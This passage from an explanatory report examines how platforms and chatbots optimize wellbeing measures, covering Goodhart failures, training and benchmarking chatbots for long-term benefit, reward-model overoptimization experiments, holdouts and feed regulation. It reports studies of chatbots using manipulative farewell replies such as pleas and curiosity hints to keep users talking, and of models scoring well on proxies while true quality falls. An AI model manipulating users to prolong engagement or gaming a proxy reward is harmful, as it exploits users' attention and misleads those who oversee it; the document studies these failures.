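All five manipulative replies kept people longer. Curiosity explained part of the hint's effect, and anger explained some of the extra messages people sent after each of the five replies. Enjoyment explained none of either effect. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after the manipulative reply, about three quarters of the people said again that they wanted to leave.

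A company that tracked only time in the app would keep all these replies. One that also tracked long-term retention would probably drop the plea and the grabbed arm, because they make people want to quit. But it would have no reason to drop the hint, which kept people longest and did not make them more likely to want to quit, even though readers judged it more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. Tracking retention therefore guards only against manipulation that people resent enough to quit over.

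The delay was short, under 90 seconds, and people may not do what they say they would do with an imaginary app. None of these experiments measured wellbeing, but they do show that a chatbot can hold someone's attention without giving them anything they enjoy.

### Training on wellbeing itself

Since returning to a chatbot is weak evidence of benefit, a company might try to train on benefit directly. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that every provider should offer at least one optional mode trained and tested for long-term wellbeing. Users would choose whether the chatbot acted as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with them or a coach that challenges them. They could overrule its advice or change the mode at any time. The paper does not test such a mode.

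The main technical difficulty is that benefits appear late. Suppose someone has 20 conversations of 15 replies each and then answers one follow-up survey. The company has one score for 300 replies and no direct way to tell which of them helped. Anderson and colleagues suggest several signals, ranging from cheap to expensive. The last column of the table gives one way each could fail.

| Signal | Who judges | How a chatbot could score well without helping |
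|---|---|---|
| Features of a single reply, such as inviting the user to consider another point of view | Raters or another model | It adds "How might she see it?" to every answer |
| The predicted outcome of a conversation | A model trained on earlier users' outcomes | It steers people towards subjects that contented users happened to discuss |
| A comparison of whole conversations by later regret or clarity | Users, after some time | It persuades people that they have nothing to regret |
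| Follow-up surveys, including standard wellbeing scales | Users, days or weeks later | It drives away dissatisfied people, who then do not answer |

The predicted outcome could supply a score for every reply. The company would reward each one by how much it changed the prediction:

reward for a reply = prediction after it − prediction before it

Suppose the model initially predicts a 40% chance that a user will report progress a month later. The prediction rises to 45% after one reply and falls to 43% after the next, so the rewards for those replies are +5 and −2. If the user does report progress, the company counts the outcome as 100% and adds a final reward of +57. The total is +60, which is the real outcome minus the starting prediction.

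The middle predictions cancel out, so errors in them may slow the training but don't change which behaviour earns the highest total. That protection disappears if the company stops asking users and uses the final prediction as the outcome. The chatbot would then earn rewards for any reply that raised the prediction, whether or not it helped the user. Anderson and colleagues point out that even with real answers, this technique can't determine which outcome a company ought to measure.

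As with feeds, a company would need thousands of real answers from users to detect a small difference in wellbeing between two versions of a chatbot, and training needs much finer distinctions. The question also has to be about the user's life, because people who have become attached to a chatbot may say that it helped them, and Kirk and colleagues' trial shows that attachment can grow without an improvement in health.

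Anderson and colleagues address the worry that follow-up surveys would become surveillance by proposing voluntary participation and minimal data collection. They answer the charge of paternalism by saying that users would choose the mode and could reject its advice. These protections are reasonable, but a voluntary mode will attract people who already want to hear disagreement. We may learn little from its results about people who prefer flattery, who may be the ones who most need a different chatbot.

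They also reject adding features such as break reminders without changing the training, because a model trained for approval would keep undermining those features. The same conflict could arise in management. A good coach may help someone until they no longer need to talk to it, and an executive who judges the mode by daily users would see that as a failure.

### Grading chatbots without waiting for outcomes

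A benchmark is a fixed set of tests that a company can run on a chatbot before releasing it. Anderson and colleagues want benchmarks that distinguish sympathy for a user's feelings from agreement with the user's claims. They also want companies to test how regret or reliance develops over many turns, and to repeat those tests after every major update. Such tests are much quicker than a month-long trial, but they measure what the chatbot does, so its effect on people must be inferred.

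A chatbot that seeks a relationship less strongly is not always safer. Kirk and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 to score 100 models from 1 to 10 on how strongly they sought a relationship in their answers to 100 prompts. Scores rose by almost a point a year from 2023 to 2025. In the trial, however, attachment peaked at a moderate setting of +0.5 and was lower at +1. A company that cut its chatbot from +1 to +0.5 would lower its score but make its users more attached. The median model released in 2025 was at about +0.28, fairly close to that peak.

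The coldest setting also did harm. Among people who chose to say goodbye to the AI at that setting, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other settings. A benchmark that simply rewarded distance would favour the coldest setting.

A test based on De Freitas and colleagues' audit would be easier to interpret, because few people want a chatbot to plead with them when they leave. But it would cover only the chatbot's reply to the farewell. A chatbot could say goodbye politely and still hold people back by promising earlier to tell them a secret at the end of the conversation. Judges would catch this only if they also read the messages before the goodbye.

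## Whether meaning and connection can be optimized at all

Better questions, larger surveys and longer trials could correct many of the faults in platforms' wellbeing measures. Some critics doubt that this would be enough, because they think meaning and connection are the wrong kind of thing to optimize. In their view, even an excellent measure would fail once a platform trained on it. Their arguments are easy to confuse with one another, but they need different answers.

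### Care that nobody arranged

A birthday message from an old friend pleases people partly because the friend remembered. Suppose a woman has 10 close friends and 100 acquaintances on a platform, and 60% of the friends and 5% of the acquaintances write to her without a reminder. She gets 11 messages, 6 of them from close friends. The platform then starts sending reminders, and the shares rise to 90% and 45%. She now gets 54 messages, only 9 of them from close friends, so a message is much weaker evidence that the sender is close to her.

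So far this is a causal effect in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense, and a better measure might deal with it, for instance by counting only messages from people who also write at other times. The constitutive argument goes further and holds that remembering unprompted is part of what makes the message an act of care. On this view, a friend who wrote only because of the reminder gave her something less valuable, even if the words were the same. No survey question could fix this, because the platform has changed the good itself as well as the evidence for it.

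Taken strictly, the argument would also discount connections that people value. Every comment on a ranked feed depends on an engineer's decision about which posts to show, yet people still value comments from their friends. A host may seat two shy guests together, and nobody thinks less of the friendship that follows. Many people put their mother's birthday in a calendar. The value of a connection seems to depend on whether people respond for their own reasons, whoever arranged the occasion. Couchsurfing, for example, arranged for strangers to meet, but guests and hosts decided what to talk about over dinner.

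This reply is a much better defense of arranging occasions, such as reunions, than of producing the response itself, as a ready-made "Congratulations!" button does. Optimizing the number of messages does not take this difference into account, and such buttons raise the count more easily than reunions do. The constitutive argument is therefore a good argument against optimizing signs of care, but a weaker one against optimizing how close people become.

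If prompted messages are worth less, a survey about closeness should show it, as long as recipients know about the prompts. Recipients who don't know may feel closer because they wrongly believe the message was unprompted, and the survey results would look like a success. A company could tell a random half of recipients that the sender had received a reminder before writing. If they felt less close to the sender than the other half did, that would give the constitutive argument some support.

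### Aiming at one's own happiness

The philosopher John Stuart Mill made a related claim. He thought people find happiness only when their minds are on something else. *Can Seeking Happiness Make People Happy?* (Mauss, Tamir and colleagues, 2011) tested a version of this idea. It starts from the fact that a goal also sets a standard for judging results. A student who badly wants high grades may be disappointed with a B, but the disappointment doesn't lower the grade. Someone who badly wants to be happy becomes less happy when they are disappointed with how they feel. This should happen mostly on good occasions, such as a birthday party, when people can't blame their circumstances.

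The researchers first surveyed 59 women around Denver. Those who valued happiness more were less satisfied with their lives and had more symptoms of depression, but only if they had been under relatively little stress. Unhappiness could also make people value happiness more, so the researchers ran an experiment with 69 other women. Some read a made-up newspaper article claiming that happier people are more successful, healthy and popular. Others read the same text with "making accurate judgments" in place of happiness. Each woman then watched a two-minute film clip of either a figure skater winning a gold medal or a man losing his wife.

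Among the women who saw the skater, those who had read the happiness article felt less happy than the others. They were also more disappointed with their feelings, at 3.1 compared with 1.7 on a nine-point scale. The article made no significant difference to women who saw the sad clip. Its readers had tried harder to feel good whichever clip they saw, so Mauss and colleagues attribute the lower happiness to how people judged their progress rather than the goal or the effort.

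The main comparison rests on only 35 women. A sample that small can reliably detect only differences of about 0.95 SD or more, and its significant results tend to overstate the true effect. Several later studies repeated the survey instead of the experiment, with mixed results. *Psychological inflexibility and valuing happiness*, a study of Spanish women, found a connection with only one of three measures of wellbeing, negative feelings.

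The way people pursue happiness also seems to matter. Hansenne (2021) surveyed 683 people in Belgium for *Valuing Happiness is Not a Good Way of Pursuing Happiness*. Life satisfaction was lower among people who valued happiness more (standardized coefficient −0.15), but higher among people who planned their days around things they expected to enjoy (0.27). Hansenne points out that people who are already happy may find such planning easier.

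Culture may matter too. Hansenne summarizes an earlier cross-country comparison in which valuing happiness correlated with wellbeing at −0.26 in the United States, 0.31 in Russia and 0.25 in East Asia. People in Russia and East Asia tended to seek happiness through contact with others. This fits the suggestion in Mauss, Savino and colleagues' *The pursuit of happiness can be lonely* that striving for one's own good feelings can damage connections with other people.

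The most useful qualification comes from *Unpacking the Pursuit of Happiness* (Zerwas, Ford and colleagues, 2024), which separates aspiring to happiness, or treating it as an important goal, from concern about happiness, or judging how happy one is. Across five samples totaling 1,815 people, those with more concern had lower wellbeing, both at the time and later, but those with higher aspirations did not. Daily diaries suggested that this was partly because concerned people felt worse about their own feelings during pleasant events. These results are correlational, but they agree with the experiment that the problem lies in judging one's own happiness.

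It is still unclear whether a platform can aim at happiness on a user's behalf. The harm in pursuing happiness seems to come from people checking their own feelings, and a feed can rank posts by predicted wellbeing without asking viewers to do that. People often succeed when they try to make others happy. For example, someone can plan a surprise party to make a friend happy, and the friend will be busy greeting guests rather than checking how happy they feel.

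The findings would apply more directly to a platform that displayed a daily mood score or asked after every video whether it had made the user happy. An aim set by others can also affect people who notice it. *Perceiving societal pressure to be happy is linked to poor well-being*, a study of 7,443 people in 40 countries, found that people who felt more pressure from society to be happy tended to have worse wellbeing, especially in happier countries. This may be because unhappy people notice the pressure more. A company could test whether asking people about their happiness affects it by randomly varying how often it asks, then giving everyone the same survey some months later.

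### When users adopt the score

A platform's measure can also become the user's own goal. In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a relative's long European holiday with two friends who refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners because they had not met their daily Fitbit targets. Nguyen calls this value capture. It happens when someone with rich or still-forming values encounters a simplified version of them, often a number, and that version comes to dominate their decisions without being adjusted to their situation. On social media, for example, a person might join Twitter to connect with people and have fun, but end up caring more about likes, retweets and followers.

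Value capture, in which a person's goal moves towards a proxy, can hide a Goodhart failure, in which the proxy moves away from its target. Suppose a woman's answer to "Was your time well spent?" depends on how close she feels to her friends (weighted 0.8) and how many likes she gets (weighted 0.2). If closeness and likes are unrelated and vary equally, her answers over many weeks will correlate at 0.97 with closeness and 0.24 with likes. If she comes to care mainly about likes and the weights swap, the correlations swap too. The company would then see likes become an excellent predictor of her satisfaction, even though she is no closer to anyone.

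Nguyen thinks that someone who comes to want likes and gets them can still be worse off, even if she adopted the measure willingly. Drawing on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, he argues that people find good values by trying them out and noticing whether they feel engaged or bored. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he first tried to advance up the standard difficulty scale and was miserable. He then looked for elegant climbs and tried to do them delicately, and he came home from climbing trips restored. Organizations design their measures to count and compare many people, so those measures are unlikely to suit any one person as well as values found by trying them out. Nguyen doesn't claim that value capture is always wrong, since a clear goal can motivate people, but he thinks the downside is easy to overlook.

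The best reply draws on his own distinction between value capture and the controlled use of a proxy. A person can aim at a daily step count for a few months, then keep, change or drop the target depending on whether their body feels better. A platform can treat a wellbeing measure the same way if someone regularly compares it with the richer goal and has the authority to replace it. It can also hide its predicted "worth your time" scores, so that users can't adopt them as goals the way they can adopt follower counts.

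Hiding a score from users doesn't protect the company's staff from value capture. Nguyen argues that groups can undergo it too, and that people may keep describing their values in the old terms while using a metric to judge every particular case. Facebook may have done this when it kept speaking of meaningful interactions but judged proposed changes by its points formula. Nguyen has also seen many cases in which people began by using a proxy harmlessly and realized only years later that they had forgotten the larger goal. A review is therefore useful only if the reviewers have evidence besides the metric.

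### When the measurer has a stake

Governments have faced a similar choice about whether to maximize their citizens' happiness. In *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?*, Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer (2008) argue that they should not, even though researchers have become much better at measuring happiness. Frey and Stutzer (2011) also stress that governments have an incentive to manipulate the happiness indicator in their favour.

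People have little reason to lie on a happiness survey when nothing depends on the results. Once the results become an official target, a citizen who wants more spending on his town has a reason to report misery, and a government facing an election has a reason to make the average look good. Suppose 10% of people live in hospitals and care homes and report an average happiness of 4 out of 10, while everyone else reports an average of 7.3. The national average is about 7. If the government stops surveying hospitals and care homes, the reported average rises to 7.3 without anyone becoming happier.

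*Happiness and public policies fundamental issues* (2022) adds that governments find it harder to distort existing economic indicators such as gross national product. It concludes that constitutional rules can reduce the distortion of a happiness index but can't eliminate it.

A platform has more control over its measure than most governments have over theirs, because it writes the questions, chooses whom to ask and decides what to publish. Its users have less reason to answer strategically, since few know how the company uses the answers. A company that uses a measure only to guide its own decisions would gain little by falsifying it, although a team that earns bonuses for raising the number might benefit. The incentive to falsify it would grow if regulators or advertisers began to reward platforms for high wellbeing scores.

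Frey and Stutzer's argument is about who controls a measure, so it would apply even to a perfectly valid one. The natural remedy is to have someone with no stake in the result collect the answers. Frey and Stutzer propose using happiness research to choose better institutions instead of maximizing an index. A related paper from Stutzer also mentions procedural utility, the value people place on how a decision is made, apart from its result. By that reasoning, a feed that asks users what they want could be better for them than one that guesses just as accurately.

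### Different lives, different goods

A single measure may also fit some people badly because people need different things. Docherty and Biega compare a person who searches for the nearest yoga studio with one who searches for the nearest bar. Judging which search did more for wellbeing requires a view of what is good for each person, and researchers don't agree on one. Docherty and Biega cite a review that found 45 versions of wellbeing in the sense of living well rather than feeling good, and 63 measures of them. They also point out that questionnaires about personal satisfaction give duty and social harmony less weight in a good life than some cultures do.

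Platforms also can't observe much of what matters. Docherty and Biega considered which of the problems covered by an eight-question test for internet addiction would show up in usage data. They concluded that only two were likely to: needing more and more time online and repeatedly failing to cut down. A platform can't tell from clicks that someone has lied to their family about their use or put their job at risk.

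Wellbeing depends on outside conditions, which limits what a platform can achieve more than what it can measure. In a large randomized test, both groups contain about the same share of people with poor housing or a bad job, so these conditions don't bias the comparison. A bigger problem is that the same change can have opposite effects on people in different circumstances. Docherty and Biega cite evidence that some people with high stress and low self-esteem play games heavily as an escape. A feature that cuts playing time might give one person back her evenings and take away another's only relief, and the average effect would be zero if the benefit and harm were equal.

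People find different things meaningful, which is a good reason not to use one standard for everybody. A platform could instead ask users whether an evening online had helped with whatever matters most to them. One person's 4 out of 5 may then mean something different from another's. Because a randomized test compares group averages, this does little harm unless the change being tested also alters people's standards, as it might through value capture, for example.

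Docherty and Biega think that users are probably best placed to say what is good for them, and recommend involving them in the design. They note that taking part is a burden users did not ask for, and that a platform would have to intrude on users' lives to infer the same things from data. They also want designers to consider not building a product if its risks are too high.

### The case for better design

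People who think design can solve these problems can point out that the known failures had identifiable faults. Facebook's formula gave an insult as many points as a kind word of the same length. Watch time included hours that people regretted, and users give a chatbot's advice a thumbs-up before they have acted on it. Such failures are evidence against particular measures, and a designer who knows the fault can look for a measure without it.

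van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2024), in *Positive AI*, treat wellbeing in this spirit, as a set of design challenges. They point out that a video service such as Netflix can change more than its recommendations. It could alter autoplay, adopt different metrics in the boardroom or support a club whose members watch together. They are also candid about what is missing. Designers lack methods for turning a few people's detailed accounts of their lives into measures that work for millions, and wellbeing changes slowly while systems optimize quickly.

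Since his work at Couchsurfing, Joe Edelman has gone furthest in trying to find out what meaning consists of for particular people. He describes meaning in terms of values, which he defines as the ways of acting and relating to others that a person finds worthwhile. Software can make these easier or harder. The School for Social Design teaches designers to be specific about such values and to analyse the hard steps in living by them. It also has them test a system's rules on groups, because some problems, such as self-image problems on Instagram, don't appear when designers test one user at a time.

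An invented example shows how this differs from a satisfaction survey. A man says he uses a platform to keep up with friends. When asked about a time that mattered, he remembers an old friend asking how much he was drinking, and the relief of answering honestly. He values candour with a few people, and the hard step is admitting something embarrassing. A feed that shows his posts to 400 people makes that step harder, however many friendly comments he gets. A better design might help him start a conversation with one friend and, a month later, ask both of them whether they had been able to speak openly.

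This is a more promising target than a count of comments. Popowski and colleagues' experiment with custom feeds also suggests that an interview can improve on people's first description of what they want. But a team with a quota of candid conversations might prompt people to confess things, and users might learn to fake candour. There seems to be no published long-term test of whether optimizing for values people describe in this way improves their lives.

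The argument from identifiable faults also has a weakness, because someone can usually find a fault in the measure after any failure. If meaning can't be optimized, attempts to optimize it would produce a long series of failures, each with its own explanation, much like the record so far.

### Predictions that separate the views

A better test would compare how much of the original relation between measure and target survives optimization. If the relation held perfectly, a rise of one SD in the measure would bring a rise in the target of r SD, where r is their correlation before optimization. The loss is then

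shortfall = 1 − (observed rise in target / expected rise in target)

Suppose a company spends a year optimizing a comment score that has a correlation of 0.3 with closeness, as measured by an independent survey. Closeness rises by only 0.1 SD for each SD of the score, a shortfall of two thirds from the 0.3 SD expected from the correlation. The company then adopts a measure with a correlation of 0.6. If closeness now rises by 0.5 SD for each SD of the new measure, the shortfall has shrunk to one sixth, as the design view predicts. If closeness rises by only 0.2 SD, the shortfall is still two thirds, which would favour the critics.

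The critics have different reasons for expecting a shortfall, so they should also expect it in different places:

| View | What should happen to the shortfall | What would count against the view |
|---|---|---|
| Better design can succeed | It shrinks with each better measure and stays small | Each new measure loses as much as the last one |
| Prompted care is worth less | It persists for prompted messages, but not for meetings that people choose | People value a message just as much after learning of the prompt |
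| Users adopt the score | It seems to shrink in users' own answers, but persists when judged by the goals they had on joining | Users who see scores keep the same goals as users who don't |
| Meaning depends on context | It persists with one question for everybody and shrinks with personal ones | One question works equally well for people with very different lives |
| Measurers manipulate | It grows when rewards depend on the measure, even if the question stays the same | The company's figures still match an outside survey after the rewards begin |

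The raw gap between measure and target can't settle whether meaning and connection can be optimized, because a measure with a 0.3 correlation to its target leaves a large gap even if optimization does no damage. Finding the same shortfall with a second measure wouldn't prove that optimization is impossible in principle either, since both measures might share an unnoticed fault. A shared fault would be less likely if several unrelated measures had the same shortfall.

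No platform appears to have published these figures for any measure. The choice of measure would matter whichever side is right. In the example, if the shortfall were two thirds both times, the second measure would still bring people twice as much closeness as the first for the same rise in score.

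## Safeguards that keep a wellbeing measure informative

A company can work out how much less informative optimization has made a wellbeing measure only if it also has a measure that it doesn't optimize. Most other safeguards also depend on having an unoptimized measure, because without one the company can't tell when to stop optimizing or whether a repair to the wellbeing measure has worked.

### A check measure kept out of training

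A check measure is a separate estimate of the target that engineers never use to train a model or rank posts. For example, a platform that ranks posts by predicted "worth your time" answers could ask a random sample of users every month how close they feel to their friends, and keep the answers from the ranking team.

The experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* show why it helps to keep one measure out of the optimization. The researchers treated one large reward model's score, the "gold" score, as true quality. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 comparisons labelled by the large model. They then optimized a language model against a smaller model's score and used the gold score only to check the results. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

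One of their two methods, best-of-n, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score then follows the curve

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

where d is how far the method has moved the model's answers from where they started. (Formally, d is the square root of a quantity called KL, which for this method equals log n − (n − 1)/n.) The early gain per unit of distance is α, and β determines how quickly the gain disappears. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning, the other method, retrains the model itself. Its curve, d × (α − β × log d), also rises and then falls.

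The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers to choose from | KL | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0.66 |

With these values, choosing from 60,000 answers is barely better than choosing from four, although the proxy score is far higher. The researchers chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it successfully on up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training comparisons reduced the decline.

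The gold score came from a model, so the experiments don't capture any difference between its labels and what people want. Later work by El-Mhamdi and Hoang on very large errors suggests that the curve doesn't hold in every case. An average over all users can also hide harm to a few, as in the 2024 experiment with simulated ratings, so a company should look at its check measure separately for groups that may be at risk.

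A check measure also becomes less reliable if a company uses it to choose between versions. Suppose a team tests 20 equally good feeds, and each result has a standard error of 0.01 SD. On average, the winner will appear about 0.019 SD better than it is. The team can correct for this by retesting the winner on users who weren't in the first test.

### Long holdouts

A check may need to run for years. When Facebook tested a feed with fewer quality terms, users were more active after one month but less active after two years. Cunningham and colleagues report that switching off the terms for clickbait and "ads farms" had the biggest effect.

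A two-week launch test would probably have counted in favour of removing the terms. The size of the two-year loss isn't public, but an invented formula shows how the result could reverse:

change in activity = 0.5% − 0.1% × months since the change

Activity is up 0.45% after two weeks, down 0.1% after six months and down 1.9% after two years. Running the two-week test on more people would only make the misleading 0.45% estimate more precise.

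The real experiment measured activity, so it doesn't show that clickbait made people's lives worse. A long holdout can test whether it did if the company also surveys both groups, but the survey has to include people who leave. Otherwise, if 600 of 1,000 users are satisfied and a new ranking drives away 100 of the other 400, measured satisfaction rises from 60% to 67%.

### Limits on how hard to optimize

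The simplest limit is early stopping, which means stopping optimization when the check measure stops improving. In the best-of-n table, that would be at about 148 answers. Engineers can also subtract from the proxy score a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. In the 2022 experiments with reinforcement learning, this penalty worked much like early stopping. At any given distance from the starting point, it raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

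A feed can apply a similar limit by giving survey predictions a small weight, as Meta did with its modest boost for Reels. This mainly addresses the extremal effect, because the feed stays closer to conditions the company has studied.

A platform can't easily set a limit in advance on how strongly it optimizes for its wellbeing measure. Under El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough rule for heavy-tailed errors, the measure would need a correlation of 0.99995 with the goal for the platform to safely show only the top 1% of posts. No survey prediction is likely to come close, so the platform has to find the limit by measuring results as it optimizes.

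A system can also stay within a limit on average KL divergence while changing a great deal for a few people. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* warns that small, well-targeted changes can substantially alter a model's behaviour. Suppose training changes a chatbot's answers to 2% of users by a KL of 10 and leaves the rest alone. The average KL is only 0.2, which is less than the KL from choosing the best of four answers. A company could catch this by measuring KL separately for different kinds of users and conversations.

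### Several measures, or a narrower one

Combining measures can reduce regressional error and cover attributes that a single score leaves out. The benefit depends on whether the measures make different mistakes. If k measures have equal error variance and their errors have a correlation of c, then

error variance of the average = error variance of one × (c + (1 − c)/k)

Averaging four measures removes 75% of the error variance if their errors are uncorrelated, but only 15% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. Errors may well be that correlated when a platform predicts the answers to four survey questions from the same clicks.

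A weighted sum also lets creators make up for a low score on one measure by exploiting another. A post that scores 95 for "worth your time" and 15 for "helped me feel close to someone" averages 55 and beats a post that scores 50 on both. Ranking by the lower of the two scores would reverse the order, but it would also push down a good recipe that didn't help anyone feel close to someone.

Some companies have had more success with narrower targets. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that "a narrow scope works" and that it is possible to reduce unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers but quite difficult to increase general wellbeing. Changes in a narrow target can be easier to detect, which helps explain the difference. If the share of teenagers who report unwanted contact falls from 8% to 6%, detecting the change takes about 2,500 answers per group. If each teenager spared the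 contact gains half a standard deviation (SD) of wellbeing, the average gain is 0.01 SD, and detecting it takes about 157,000 answers per group.

Self-reports matter even for a narrow target, because software that detects harassment can miss cases that depend on the relationship between two people. Meta has surveyed users to estimate what share experienced bullying, nudity or other problems in the past seven days. The choice of question also matters, because a simple count of incidents can miss a change in their severity. In 2020, Instagram found that recent changes had made bullying less severe, by users' reports, but no less common.

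A company can also improve a narrow measure without helping people. It might block every message from strangers, including welcome ones from classmates, or the unwanted messages might move to another app. The survey should therefore also ask about welcome contact and about unwanted contact on other apps.

### Agreement across diverse users

Bridging-based ranking rewards posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. It defends against adversarial effects because a publisher can't do well just by stirring up one side. If a feed ranks posts by the lower of the two sides' approval rates, an attack post with 90% approval on one side and 5% on the other scores 5, while a post about a flood rescue with 60% and 55% approval scores 55.

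There is some evidence that agreement among people with different views indicates quality. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Facebook study from 2020 in which content that drew a politically diverse audience was of much higher quality, with more helpful and respectful language. Twitter's researchers found that fact-checking notes with diverse support scored better for helpfulness and for correcting false information. Neither result concerns wellbeing. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, one of the five algorithms used predictions of agreement between Republicans and Democrats, but the five together had no detectable effect on wellbeing.

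People can fake diverse approval. Suppose 2 of 40 readers on the other side approve of the attack. If its supporters use 20 fake accounts to pose as approving readers from that side, approval there rises from 5% to 37%. Some platforms use caps and user trust scores to limit the influence of coordinated reports and blocks, and they could treat fake approval the same way. The signal also suits public posts better than private connections, because many valuable posts, such as a message to three old friends about a divorce, have no broad audience.

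### The Knight-Georgetown proposals

All of these safeguards depend on companies choosing to use them and reporting the results honestly. Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Better Feeds*, propose rules to encourage both. The authors were a working group convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre on technology policy. They want platforms to disclose:

- the inputs to their ranking and roughly how much each one counts;
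- how they measure long-term value to users;
- the metrics they use to judge the teams that design the ranking.

Platforms would also run holdouts of at least 12 months, with a new group each year. They would compare retention, survey answers and measures of harm or benefit, such as wellbeing. They would publish the overall results and let an independent auditor inspect the experiment.

The rule about team metrics would help outsiders recognise when business goals override a wellbeing measure, for example when a company says it optimizes for satisfaction but judges its ranking team by daily visits.

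Moehring and colleagues point out several ways a company could cheat. It could publish one set of team metrics and use another. It could neglect the holdout's software so that the new feed looks better by comparison. It could also make the weight on viewing time look 60 times smaller by measuring time in seconds instead of minutes. To prevent this, the group wants companies to adjust each weight for how much its signal varies. Audits should make the first two tricks harder.

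The annual holdout tests a year's changes together, so the benefit of a faster app could hide the harm from a worse ranking. Each new holdout also starts from the current feed, so a platform that already harms its users could report no difference every year as long as it got no worse. Regular outside surveys, which regulators in Britain and Australia already run, could help reveal such long-standing problems.

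Holdouts can also harm the people in them. In a lawsuit described in Biometric Update's *TikTok gave children placebo safety controls in undisclosed experiments, New York alleges*, the state alleges that TikTok withheld a protection against repeated distressing videos from about 10% of its American users in early 2022. The state also alleges that in 2023 the company gave some users a reset button that didn't reset their recommendations. Moehring and colleagues would let a company extend changes that prevent direct and immediate harm to the holdout, but their wording doesn't require it.

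### What lawmakers and companies have adopted

The Knight-Georgetown Institute turned its proposals into the *Better Feeds Model Bill* (2025), and legislators have introduced parts of it in several states. The institute's *Minnesota Lawmakers Introduce State Legislation Modeled on KGI’s Better Algorithmic Feeds Guidelines* reports that two Minnesota bills include long-term impact assessments and that the full model reached the Illinois Senate. *KGI Applauds Introduction of State Legislative Provisions* (2026) reports that an Alabama bill covers ranking weights and user controls but does not require holdouts. These announcements report that the bills were introduced, not that they passed.

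Several states have instead restricted feeds for minors. The Illinois law described in CBS News' *Pritzker signs law regulating how social media platforms interact with children* bars companies from using a minor's viewing history to choose posts. California has banned addictive feeds for anyone under 16, according to the Associated Press' *California Governor Signs Laws Aimed at Protecting Kids From Social Media* (2026). New York's rules, summarized in Mondaq's *New York Becomes First State To Restrict Addictive Social Media Features* (2026), will give minors a feed from accounts they follow unless a parent consents to another. As reported, none of the three states requires platforms to run holdouts or disclose wellbeing metrics under these measures.

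Meta's August 2026 settlement with 29 states comes somewhat closer. Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States* (2026) reports that an independent auditor will evaluate the required changes and issue public summaries. The National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* (2026) reports that the auditor will have broad access to company information. Neither account mentions a holdout.

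Companies already have some of the figures that disclosure rules would cover. Chapman and Steinberg (2026) note in *What US Lawsuits Reveal About Platform Design That DSA Reports Don’t* that internal metrics rarely appear in the risk assessments platforms file in Europe, although American lawsuits show that companies track them closely. At the Meta trial, an internal document showed that only 1.8% of teenagers used Instagram's "Take a Break" feature. Meta and Twitter have voluntarily published results from long holdouts on advertising and personalized feeds, but no large platform seems to have adopted the full set of proposals.

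### A worked audit

Suppose a photo app has ranked posts for a year by how it predicts users would answer a "worth your time" question. The average prediction is 5% higher for users with the new ranking than for a holdout group without it. A survey about closeness to friends, used as a check, shows no difference between the groups. The share of posts with captions such as "Wait for the end, it's worth it" has risen from 2% to 12%.

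The auditor first checks whether the survey could have detected a benefit. Suppose the 5% rise equals 0.1 SD across users, and before the launch users' average predictions correlated at 0.3 with closeness. If raising the predictions had the full effect this correlation suggests, closeness would rise by 0.03 SD. With 20,000 answers per group, the 95% range runs from about −0.02 to 0.02 SD, which excludes that gain. With 2,000 answers per group, the range would be about three times as wide and would include the gain, so the auditor would need more data before going further.

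What the auditor does next depends on the pattern:

| Finding | What it would indicate | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions rose, but real "worth your time" answers did not | The prediction model is making larger errors | Compare its errors on old and new posts |
| The errors are mainly on posts with the new captions | Creators are gaming the ranking | Retrain the model and try it on a random group |
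| The errors are similar on all high-scoring posts | A regressional or extremal effect | Reduce the survey's weight for a random group |
| Real answers rose as much as predictions | A causal error, or a question with little connection to closeness | Change something else that might bring friends closer |
| Managers rejected changes that raised answers but reduced visits | Business goals overrode the measure | Test the rejected changes against a holdout |

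In this case real answers rose by only 1%. The auditor therefore asks current users about posts that all have a 70% predicted chance of a yes. Users answer yes 69% of the time both for posts from before the launch and for new posts without the special captions, so the age of the posts doesn't explain the errors. For new posts with the captions, they answer yes 48% of the time. This is good evidence of an adversarial Goodhart failure in the predictions, because they still work for ordinary posts but fail for the kind that creators now make more often.

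The holdout can't show whether those posts also harm users, since both groups see them. The company could hide them from a random group for three months and compare that group's closeness with everyone else's. It should also retrain the prediction model. If real answers then improve but closeness stays flat, gaming was only part of the problem. The original correlation of 0.3 may have arisen because people with close friends enjoy their feeds more. To find what does affect closeness, the company could show another random group more posts from their close friends and ask both them and those friends how close they feel.
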